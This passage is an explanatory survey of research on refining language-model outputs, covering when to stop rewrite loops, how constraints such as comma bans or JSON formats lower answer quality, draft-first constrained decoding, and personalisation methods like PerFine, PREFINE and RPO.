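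The 12 smaller open models always chose the most probable next token, which makes exact repeats more likely than in ordinary use. But some newer models repeat themselves even when their tokens are sampled with normal randomness. In Yen and colleagues' coding tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's rewrites were identical to the attempt that had just failed, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a failed attempt this way.

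A repeat is a good reason to stop. Among exact-length runs that were still failing after four rounds, Jiang and colleagues compared those made up entirely of repeats with those that had none, adjusting for how far each text was from its target. The repeating runs had about 95% lower odds of succeeding in the remaining rounds. This doesn't prove that repeating causes failure, since both may come from the same weakness, but repeats don't have to cause failure to be a reliable sign of when to stop.

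Leaving a failed attempt in the conversation may make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models with a failed tool call and its error message in their transcript. The models became more likely to write the same call again, and they copied it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the old call, regardless of the error message's content.

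That suggests an easy remedy, deleting the earlier versions. Jiang and colleagues tried this at points where a model had just repeated itself, continuing each run once with the whole conversation and once with only the request, the current version and the latest report. Without the history, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 percentage points more likely to write something new, and GLM-4 9B was 49 points more likely. Most runs still failed, though successes rose from nine to 18 out of 83 for Llama and from four to ten out of 120 for GLM.

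The results were less encouraging with other models and constraints. When Falcon-H1 7B had to end its sentences with certain words, deleting the history made it 61 points less likely to write something new. Final success barely changed in most of the nine combinations of model and task.

Shortening the history can also hurt results. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success hardly changed on coding and instruction-following tasks but fell by 14 points on medical questions, probably because a summary loses details that a long answer about a patient contains.

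Switching to a different rewriter may work better, but Jiang and colleagues tested this only from the first draft, not from the point where a model had got stuck.

### Five versions with and without guidance

In RefineBench, the checklist test by Lee and colleagues, models had five turns, one for a first answer and four for rewrites. The table shows the share of answers that met the whole checklist.

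| Model | First answer | After four rewrites without feedback | After four rewrites with the failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points and many got slightly worse, so extra rounds don't make up for a missing checker. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% after two rewrites, and the last two added only four points.

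In the version without feedback, the models could choose when to stop. On average they stopped around the third or fourth turn, when fewer than a third of the answers met the checklist, so letting a model decide when its answer is finished is a poor stopping rule.

Unguided rewriting can also lose good material. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third versions, 19.1% of the checks went from pass to fail and 8.1% from fail to pass. Keeping the best version would prevent this loss if the system has a checker to identify that version. This safeguard matters less when programs give exact feedback on length. In Jiang and colleagues' test, no earlier version was closer to the target length than the last one in 90% of the larger models' failed runs.

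Naming the faults brought most large models close to perfect on RefineBench but left many models failing the exact-feedback test, which required a different kind of repair. Naming a failed RefineBench item can reveal missing content, but telling a model that its text is 12 words too long doesn't tell it which words to cut, and edits made for other reasons change the count again.

The results for the two Llama models show that these are separate skills. Llama 3.1 70B did far better than the 8B model on RefineBench, where knowledge of law or mathematics helps, but slightly worse on average in the exact-feedback test. Writing a short business email with a word limit is closer to the exact-feedback test, while writing a legal memo that must cover certain points is closer to RefineBench.

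Users' comments also help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed the problem in a natural answer 70% of the time without the user's feedback and 89% of the time with it. For a small model, the rates were 26% and 53%. These models did much better without feedback than RefineBench's results would suggest, perhaps because they had to fix one problem rather than satisfy a ten-item checklist.

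The feedback has to reflect the actual requirements. Yen and colleagues had a critic comment on five models' answers to questions that depended on specialist material. When the critic had the grading criteria, the models went on to meet 73.8% of the requirements they had previously failed, compared with 36.8% when it didn't, which was about the same as when they started again with no feedback.

### Repairing mistakes with tools

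Models that use tools, such as a database search, can break constraints on their actions as well as on their answers. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 such tasks. Each task had about seven types of constraint, such as a limit on the number of tool calls, a required order of calls or a format for the final answer. A program checked every step and sent the model a detailed report of any violation.

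Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, and no other model reached 60%. OpenAI o3 corrected only 19%. The next table shows how much these repairs contributed when the models' reasoning mode was on.

| Model | Tasks solved with no violations | Tasks solved, including those with repaired violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
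| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved more tasks because it was better at fixing its mistakes. Someone who compared only first attempts would therefore pick the wrong model for a system that gives feedback.

More reasoning raised the correction rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but some of the others became more confident in their mistakes. For example, when told to call certain tools at the same time, Seed-2.0-Pro reasoned that it had already called one of them and ignored the instruction.

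These correction rates are lower than the strongest results on text, partly because actions are harder to revise. A writer can delete a comma at any time, but a model that has used up its tool calls may be unable to finish the task. The models are also older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which fixed nearly every text in the exact-feedback test. It is unclear whether those two would do as well with tools.

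### Setting the budget from a pilot run

The right number of rounds depends on the model, the constraints and the checker, so it is best to measure it on real requests:

1. Collect requests that are typical of the system's work, with enough failing drafts to show a pattern. Set some requests aside for a final test.
2. Let each candidate model rewrite its failures for up to eight rounds, using the real checker. Save every version, and don't stop at repeats yet.
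3. For each round, calculate the share of failing answers that it repairs.
4. Compare the value of those repairs with the cost of the round, and set the budget at the last round that pays for itself.
5. Turn on the stopping rules and run the system on the requests set aside. If a judge does the checking, have people read a sample of the results.

Suppose a pilot produces 100 failing emails. Each repaired email saves 20 cents of the support worker's time, and a round costs 2 cents per email, so a round pays for itself if it repairs at least 10% of the emails it receives.

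| Round | Emails still failing | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| 4 | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 29 | 1 | 3% |
| 6 | 28 | 0 | 0% |

The budget should be three rounds. The 87 rewrites in rounds four to six would cost $1.74 and save 40 cents. Running the pilot past the first poor round is worthwhile because a model that approaches its target slowly may do better later, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with exact lengths. The saved versions also show how often an answer recovers after a repeat, which indicates whether stopping at the first repeat is too strict.

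A smaller pilot can be enough to choose the model. Yen and colleagues picked a model for a coding test from its results on ten tasks, with up to three attempts and feedback after each failure. The chosen model solved 96.8% of new tasks with up to five attempts. When they chose by five independent attempts without feedback, the chosen model solved 70.8%, and the pilot cost more.

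## Answering freely first and applying the constraint afterwards

Obeying a constraint can make a model's answer worse. Ordinary refinement leaves such an answer alone because the checker finds no broken constraint. Two-pass generation tries to avoid the problem by withholding the constraint until the model has answered freely, then having it rewrite the answer to comply.

### What a ban on commas can cost

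Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, measured how much small rules about wording affect long answers. They wrote 40 prompts that call for several paragraphs, such as "Explain how vaccines work to protect against diseases". They added one of eight bans to each prompt: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", linking words such as "however", both commas and colons, or both commas and lists.

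GPT-4o then compared each answer with one the same model had written without the ban. It rated both from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly they covered the topic.

| Model | Change in rating under a ban | Pairs in which the free answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
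| Qwen3 30B-A3B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

In one example, a ban on commas cut Llama 3.1 8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297. That ban affected Qwen2.5 7B most strongly, lowering its ratings by 71%. Banning "the" harmed Llama's and Mistral's answers almost as much as banning commas, although the word has nothing to do with layout.

Because shorter answers aren't always worse, ten people with scientific or technical training also compared 960 pairs of answers from three of the models. Their ratings for thoroughness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen2.5, close to GPT-4o's figures. Ratings for the information in the answers fell more than those for readability and concision.

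The researchers also listed the factual claims in a sample of the free answers and found that the restricted answers kept 49.8% of them. This probably overstates the loss, because the figure doesn't count new claims in the restricted answers. Mistral's answers without lists were 6% longer than its free ones, and GPT-4o rated them almost as thorough, but they kept only 59% of the original claims.

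Ordinary business rules had similar effects. A rule to keep a professional tone lowered ratings by 13% for Llama 3.1 8B and 20% for Qwen2.5. When the researchers told Qwen2.5 to leave out openings such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113.

### Why the answers shrink

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether the models were unable to write full answers under a ban by using two-pass generation on ten of the prompts, with bans on commas and on "the". The table shows answer length as a share of the free answer's length.

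| Model | Ban in the first prompt | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Qwen2.5's free answer about vaccines had 402 words and seven numbered steps. With "the" banned from the start, the model wrote a single 55-word paragraph. When it rewrote the free answer under the same ban, it wrote 323 words and kept the seven steps. Qwen2.5 had more trouble with a ban on commas, where its rewrites were only 40% as long as the free answers.

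The models could therefore write much fuller answers under a ban than they did when the ban was in the original prompt. But the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which may account for part of the recovery. Adding that instruction to the original prompt would be a simpler remedy to try first.

The researchers argue that the models settle on a short answer before they start writing. A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called its internal state. The researchers fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the answer's length from this state at the last token of the prompt. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In five models, the best probes scored between 0.51 and 0.94.

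These scores are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, so a probe could predict length fairly well just by detecting the ban. That would also explain why the probes did best on the models whose answers worsened most. The first words of the answers are more direct evidence, since answers with and without a ban diverged within one to three tokens.

Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, behaved differently. The same bans lowered ratings by 8% for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 11% for the Mistral base model, but raised them by 7% for the Qwen2.5 base model. Probes on the Llama and Qwen base models scored below zero.

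Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction training teaches models a few patterns for a good answer, such as a friendly opening followed by a numbered list. If a rule blocks the pattern, the model writes a brief summary instead. The contrast between base and trained models supports this conclusion, but the base models' ratings also had less room to fall, since their free answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the trained models. If training causes the problem, training on more varied constraints might also fix it, but the researchers did not test this.

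### Scoring answers singly and side by side

Many evaluations would miss the loss. When GPT-4o mini scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, the bans lowered the average score by 3.5%. When it compared the free and restricted answers side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, scoring answers one at a time showed no loss, while side-by-side comparison showed a 12.9% loss.

A judge that sees a short answer on its own may find it accurate and clear without noticing what it leaves out. But some of the gap probably comes from differences between the two tests. The single scores averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the side-by-side score covered only thoroughness, and the judge was told to use the full scale in the side-by-side test.

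A system that rewrites answers already has the original and the rewritten answer, so it can easily have a judge compare them. Anyone testing a fine-tuned model can make the same comparison by generating an answer to each request with and without the constraint.

### Rules about format

Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with JSON and three other formats. Each of the six open models was, on average, less accurate at mathematics, science and logic when it had to use one of these formats.

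Letting these models answer freely and then reformat the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Compared with formatting in one pass, it clearly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and clearly lowered it in two. Reasoning before the answer, which works like a hidden draft, improved accuracy in 43 combinations but lowered it in 11.

Hidden reasoning preserved writing quality less well than a second pass did. Five models wrote texts in LaTeX, a typesetting format. Without reasoning, their quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points out of 100 when they wrote in one pass, and by 0.5 to 7 points when they reformatted a free draft. With reasoning, writing in one pass still lowered scores by 6 to 19 points. Removing the LaTeX codes before judging hardly changed the scores, so the prose itself had become worse.

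The newer closed models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did better, losing little or nothing on the reasoning tasks when the prompt specified a format.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to put its working and answer into a detailed JSON form. Much of the fall came from answers that reached the length limit before they were finished, so a simpler form or a higher limit might have prevented those cutoffs. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a higher limit. When the models reasoned first and filled in the form at the end, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini about 87%.

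Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost no accuracy on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, or seven of 133 problems. Fan suggests that a format hurts accuracy when the task is near the limit of what a model can do. On school mathematics, which all the models found easy, no format made a statistically clear difference.

These tests on newer models cover formats, not banned words or punctuation. The models in the comma study are small or fairly old by comparison, so it is unclear whether current ones would shorten their answers as much. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent the loss, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B.

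### How masking distorts an answer

Constrained decoding sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero, a step called masking, and then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100% again. If a permitted token had probability *p* and all the permitted tokens together had probability *α*, the token's new probability is *p*/*α*.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "If 3(2*x* − 1) = 81, what is *x*?" The correct answer is 14, but a model under masking answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. The invented probabilities below show how this can happen when the format permits only a number.

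| Next token | No draft, before masking | No draft, after masking | With a draft, before masking | With a draft, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word that starts an explanation | 90% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| "27" | 6% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| "14" | 4% | 40% | 95% | 99% |

Without a draft, the model would normally start by working through the problem. Masking prevents this and multiplies the probabilities of two hasty guesses by ten, so the wrong number becomes the most likely answer. If the model has already worked out the answer in a draft, the permitted tokens already have 96% of the probability, so masking changes very little.

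### Draft-conditioned constrained decoding

The method that Reddy and colleagues propose, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, uses the draft in this way:

1. The model answers the question freely.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, receives the question and the draft and starts the final answer.
3. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and masks the rest.
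4. The model chooses from the remaining tokens, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

The second pass rewrites the answer and guarantees that it follows the format, as long as the model has room to finish it. In the tests, all the models had to give their working and answer in JSON. The table shows their accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Free answer, no format | Masking only | Free draft, then masking |
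|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Drafting first recovered between a third and three-quarters of the accuracy lost to masking. Some of the gain came from the extra text. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total of 600 tokens, the 1.5B model's gain shrank from 23 points to about 3, although a limit that low may also have cut its drafts short.

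In the four models for which the researchers tracked this, the second pass turned at most 3.3% of wrong drafts into correct final answers. It also introduced errors, as only 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to correct final answers.

The two studies of formats differ on what lowers scores most. Reddy and colleagues found that describing the format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5 points and that masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues found average drops of 3.9 points from the prompt and 1.6 from masking. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Lee and colleagues used a judge after noticing that automatic matching missed correct mathematical answers inside formatted text. The difference matters to people who design decoding software, but drafting first improved the results in both studies.

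### Delaying the format or giving it to a separate module

A model can also write the free draft and the formatted answer in one go. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons freely until it produces the token that would normally end its answer. The software then turns on masking, and the model adds its final answer in JSON, using only 5 to 20 extra tokens.

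On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% with masking from the start, 74.7% when a larger model extracted the answer from its free text, and 77.9% with this method. Accuracy on these problems fell by over 30% in another version, where an opening brace could also turn on masking. Braces can occur in the middle of the working, so masking sometimes started too early and cut the reasoning short.

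Delaying the format suits a program that needs only the short answer at the end. It wouldn't help with the refund email, because masking can't remove commas from text written before it starts.

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) keeps the format out of the model's prompt. A separate module estimates, for each possible next token, the chance that the finished answer will fit the format. The software multiplies this chance by the model's own probability for the token. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the module estimates their chances of leading to a valid answer at 10% and 90%. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling them to add up to 1, the second token has a probability of about 86%.

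With this method, every answer fitted the format. Accuracy on school mathematics was also higher than when the prompt specified the format, at 85.2% against 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 91.7% against 90.5% for Qwen3 8B. The format was easy to meet, since the answer only had to include the phrase "The final answer is". The method takes more preparation than a second prompt, because Deng and colleagues trained the module on over a million sample answers, and the software needs access to the model's token probabilities. Two-pass generation works with any model that accepts a prompt, but the user waits longer for the answer.

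### When the model needs the constraint from the start

Withholding a constraint works only if the free draft contains what the final answer needs. If a user asks for a three-day trip without flying, a model that hasn't seen the constraint may choose a city that is hard to reach by train. The rewriter then has to plan a new trip, and may keep too much of the old one. The same applies to a vegetarian recipe or an explanation for a child. These constraints determine what the answer should contain, so the model should see them before it writes.

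A length limit also affects content. A model that isn't told about an 80-word limit may write 400 words, and the rewriter must then choose which fifth to keep. Reddy and colleagues had models write a draft first and then a summary of at most 256 tokens. A judge preferred these summaries to ones written directly under the limit in about 80% of comparisons. But the drafting prompt mentioned the limit, so the result is stronger evidence for shortening a draft written with the limit in view than for withholding the limit.

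Some formats improve a model's reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 7 to 14 percentage points when Lee and colleagues asked for a structured answer, apparently because the structure led it to work through the clues more reliably. They also warn against applying their results to code or tool calls, where the output may need to meet the constraint to be correct. If a model can take actions, withholding a rule such as "don't delete anything without asking" would be dangerous, because rewriting the model's answer afterwards can't restore a deleted email.

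A structured list makes it possible to withhold some constraints and not others. For the refund email, the system could divide them like this:

| Constraint | Show it before the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Yes | It limits how much the email can cover |
| No commas | No | The rewriter can remove commas without changing the message |
| Gives the date 14 March | Yes | The customer needs this information |
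| Friendly tone | Yes | It affects whether the email apologises and offers help |

An 80-word email has little detail to lose, so withholding the comma rule from the first draft would probably help less than it would with a long explanation. Almost every draft would also need a rewrite, whereas a model that knows the rule may follow it the first time. A company could test this by writing a sample of its emails both ways and having people compare them side by side.

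## Personal preferences and style

Users often have preferences they have never put into words. A support worker, for example, may write warm, brief emails that always explain what happens next, and may dislike a draft that reads like a form letter. Only a judge can check whether an answer fits such preferences, and the judge needs evidence of that user's taste because a colleague may want something quite different.

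### What takes the place of explicit rules

The structured context can hold that evidence in three forms:

| Form | Example for the support worker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past writing | Four earlier emails about late refunds | The judge has to work out which features matter |
| Profile | "Writes warmly and briefly, and explains what happens next" | Too vague to check precisely |
| Rubric, a list of criteria inferred from the other two | "Opens with the customer's problem" and "gives one clear next step" | The criteria may be wrong |

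Explicit constraints stay in the context and take priority. If the worker's old emails are full of commas, today's ban on commas still applies.

Samples of a person's past writing help a model imitate their style most when the format is fairly fixed. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether models could imitate more than 400 real authors from a few samples each. The models came close in news and email but had trouble with the informal style of blogs and forums.

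### How PerFine works

PerFine, which Maram, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*, refines a draft to match a user's past writing. They tested it mainly on reviews. The system receives a description of a business, book or product and the rating a user gave it, and tries to write that user's review:

1. A search model retrieves up to four of the user's past reviews and up to four reviews of the same item by other people.
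2. A model writes a draft based on these reviews.
3. A judge reads the draft and the same reviews, then comments on tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance. For relevance it relies on the other people's reviews, and for the rest on the user's own.
4. The first model rewrites the draft.
5. The judge compares the new version with the previous one and keeps whichever seems closer to the user.

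The last three steps run five times, and no model's weights change. In the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B did the writing and Qwen2.5 14B was the judge.

### What PerFine gained

Maram and colleagues ran PerFine for 2,500 users on each of three review sites. Another judge, Gemma 3 27B, scored how closely each text matched the user's actual review, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Method | Yelp | Goodreads | Amazon |
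|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, from the user's past reviews | 0.435 | 0.528 | 0.491 |
| One draft, from the user's and other people's reviews | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.525 |
| PerFine, always keeping the latest version | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.558 |
| PerFine, keeping the better version | 0.544 | 0.585 | 0.588 |

The full method scored about 9% to 12% higher than the better of the two single drafts. On Yelp, rewriting alone added 0.009, and keeping the better version (step 5) added another 0.039. On the other two sites, rewriting alone accounted for half or slightly more of the gain. Rewrites meant to sound more like the user evidently often sound less like them, so the system needs a way to reject those.

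Neither baseline chose among several drafts, so part of PerFine's lead could come simply from having more versions to pick from. But when the model wrote three rewrites per round and the judge picked the best, scores rose by at most another 0.008.

Scores climbed for three to five rounds and then levelled off. A stronger judge helped more than extra rewrites. On Yelp, the score was 0.531 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.544 with the 14-billion one, 0.577 with the 32-billion one and 0.590 with GPT-5 mini. The judge both gives the feedback and chooses the version, so we can't tell from these figures which job benefits more from a stronger judge. Even when Llama 3.1 8B judged its own drafts, it scored 0.521, compared with 0.496 for a single draft. DeCRIM's small model gained nothing from judging itself on real requests, but it had no samples of a user's writing to compare its drafts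 with.

Using a better model to write the draft can matter more than refinement. Ministral 3 14B scored 0.581 on Yelp with a single draft, higher than Llama 3.1 8B scored after five rounds of refinement with the same 14-billion-parameter judge. Refining Ministral's draft with PerFine raised its score only to 0.600.

### Style or content

Maram and colleagues had the scoring judge rate separately how closely a text sounded like the user (style) and how closely it matched what the user's review mentioned (content), with GPT-5 mini giving the feedback. On Yelp, style rose from 0.405 to 0.473 and content from 0.427 to 0.502. Both scores also rose on the other sites, with content gaining slightly more than style each time.

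The content gain may have little to do with personal taste. PerFine's feedback on content comes from other people's reviews, so a draft may improve because it now mentions something most customers complained about, such as slow service. The style gain is better evidence that the method adapts to the individual.

Another test left out the real review and compared each text with samples of the user's past writing. The gains ranged from 3% to 14%, depending on the site and on which of three models did the scoring. On 27 email-writing tasks from 19 authors, the score for matching past emails rose from 0.691 to 0.693 with Gemma as the scorer and from 0.636 to 0.677 with Llama 3.3 70B. There is therefore little evidence that PerFine would help with a support worker's emails.

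### PREFINE and its simulated reader

Ueda and Takayanagi (2025), in *PREFINE*, refined stories to suit individual readers. (A tool-calling method in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) is also called PREFINE, but it is unrelated.) The story method turns a reader's history into a rubric before it judges anything:

1. A model writes a story from a premise, knowing nothing about the reader.
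2. A model that plays an expert psychologist studies the reader's past choices or ratings and writes a description of the reader.
3. A model that plays the reader turns this description into three to five criteria for a good story.
4. The simulated reader scores the story on each criterion and suggests changes.
5. A model rewrites the story, and the last two steps repeat up to seven times.

PREFINE used Llama 3.3 70B for every role. In one test, the reader's history was a single earlier choice between two stories, and a judge trained on readers' choices compared the results. PREFINE's stories won 83% of comparisons with Self-Refine, which used the same number of rounds but a fixed rubric of general quality. They won 67% of comparisons with a single story written with the reader's history in the prompt.

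Removing parts of the method showed that the rubric did most of the work:

| What guided the simulated reader | Wins against a single story with the history in the prompt |
|---|---|
| History only | 41% |
| Description of the reader | 55% |
| History and a rubric | 66% |
| Description and a rubric | 67% |

Without a rubric or a description, several rounds of refinement did worse than writing once with the history in the prompt. With a rubric, adding the psychologist's description made almost no difference. This fits the results for explicit constraints, where judges did better with a list of separate items than with a whole text. On shorter film synopses, however, versions with and without a rubric scored about the same.

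The win rates come from a weak judge, which matched real readers' choices 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its errors were random, PREFINE could not have won more than about 63% of comparisons, even if every reader had preferred its stories. The judge may have been more accurate on the pairs that were counted, since the researchers discarded the roughly half on which its choice changed when the order was reversed. Or it may have favoured something in the refined stories that has little to do with the individual reader.

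### What 14 readers thought

Ueda and Takayanagi also ran a study with fourteen graduate students. The students first rated four film synopses and explained their ratings, which gave PREFINE a history of their preferences. Each student then read three new synopses for each of four premises and rated them from 1 to 10.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PREFINE | 7.82 |
| Self-Refine | 6.70 |
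| One version, with the reader's history in the prompt | 5.39 |

PREFINE came first for all four premises. Its 1.1-point lead over Self-Refine is the study's best evidence that personal criteria help, because both methods refine the text and produced synopses of almost the same length in the automatic tests. Its larger lead over the single version reflects general polish and extra length as well as personal fit. Self-Refine also beat the version that had the readers' history, even though it had no information about them.

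Students who thought their rubric described them well gave higher ratings to PREFINE's stories, but not to the other methods' stories. This is a good reason to let users see and correct the rubric, as Ueda and Takayanagi propose doing next. A stricter test of personalisation would have each reader compare a story refined with their own rubric against one refined with someone else's.

### Training a separate rewriter

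A company that uses a closed commercial model usually can't train it freely, but it can train a smaller model to rewrite the closed model's answers. Hao, Tan and colleagues (2025) call their version of this approach *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (RPO). GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights stay frozen, writes a generic answer, a search model retrieves relevant items from the user's history, and a trained rewriter, Qwen2.5 7B, adapts the answer to the user.

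Training the rewriter takes two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini writes worked examples that use a generic answer and an item from the user's history to reason towards the user's real answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, a program rewards the answers closest to what the user wrote or chose. The number of past items in the prompt rises from two to six during this stage, to teach the rewriter to handle longer and less relevant histories.

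The researchers trained RPO on 100 users and tested it on 50 others. The rewriter therefore had to learn how to use any user's history, and it needs no further training for a new user. The table shows four tasks from LaMP, a common test of personalisation. Word overlap is the ROUGE-1 score, where 1 is a perfect match with the user's own text.

| Method | Film tags, accuracy | Product ratings, average error | Paper titles, overlap | Tweets, overlap |
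|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 21.4% | 0.361 | 0.444 | 0.445 |
| Retrieved history in the prompt | 28.2% | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.459 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 28.7% | 0.323 | 0.463 | 0.465 |
| HYDRA | 29.1% | 0.318 | 0.473 | 0.471 |
| RPO | 35.5% | 0.252 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

RPO did best on every task, but the comparison favoured it. Its reinforcement learning stage rewarded the same measures that the researchers used for scoring, while the prompting methods had no training. HYDRA, the only trained competitor, also leaves the answering model frozen and trains small parts around it, so no baseline fine-tuned the model that writes the answers. The results therefore support training a rewriter over prompting alone, but provide little evidence about whether it beats ordinary fine-tuning.

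### What the training adds

Hao and colleagues also removed the stages of training one at a time. The scores in this experiment differ from those in the main one, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Version | Film tags, accuracy | Paper titles, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt, no rewriting | 21.3% | 0.382 |
| Untrained rewriter | 25.6% | 0.393 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 34.2% | 0.415 |
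| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.6% | 0.438 |
| Both | 40.3% | 0.488 |

An untrained rewriter helped a little, and training it helped much more. For film tags, most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. For titles, reinforcement learning then added about as much improvement as supervised fine-tuning had, perhaps because it directly rewarded word overlap.

The same rewriter, without retraining, reached between 46.5% and 46.9% accuracy on film tags with drafts from DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 or GPT-4o mini. Hao and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that RPO can work with any model. It could also mean that the rewriter determines most of the tags itself and hardly needs the draft. Training the same small model to answer without a draft would help distinguish between the two explanations.

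Two of the four tasks, tags and ratings, involve no writing style, and the other two involve very short texts. *StoryLens* (2026) works with longer texts. It trains a scoring model on readers' preferences, then uses that model to train another to rewrite existing stories.

### Can a judge know what a user likes?

PerFine and RPO measured how closely a text resembled something the user had written or chosen. This resemblance is easy to score, but people don't always want an assistant to write as they do. For example, a support worker who writes clumsily may prefer an email that is better than their own.

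Language models have difficulty judging taste even when they don't have to account for differences between users. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), people chose between pairs of creative texts matched for length and accuracy. Models without special training as judges agreed with people's choices 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, but models trained to reason about such choices before scoring reached 81.8%.

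In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a profile from a person's chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Four judges with access to the same papers and text then tried to predict which items each person had liked, but none did better than always giving the more common answer.

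Many of the complaints were about mistakes in the profile, such as terms that didn't fit the person's field or a feature of one paper attributed to all their work. A judge that relies on the same profile would repeat these mistakes, and a rewriter would then introduce them into the answer.

LLM judges may be better at judging a user's interests than their taste in writing. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges given a profile of each listener identified 66% of the episodes that the listeners found clearly unsuitable.

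### Simulated users and real ones

Few studies of personalisation include real end users. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on the subject from a leading 2025 conference and found only two that did. Of the three methods in this section, only PREFINE was tested on people whose preferences it had tried to meet.

Simulated users can make a method look better than it is. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had a model summarise articles for a set audience, such as children watching television, and learn from how each user edited the summaries. After a single edit by GPT-4o, acting as the user, the summaries needed fewer changes. With 30 people, one way of learning from edits brought no clear improvement. Another did, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because that method's group had only eight people, who mostly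 deleted sentences.

GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Some of the system's conclusions were correct but useless. For example, it noted that a user had "shortened the summary significantly" but recorded no lengths, and its next summaries were no shorter. A word limit would have been more helpful, and a program could have checked it.

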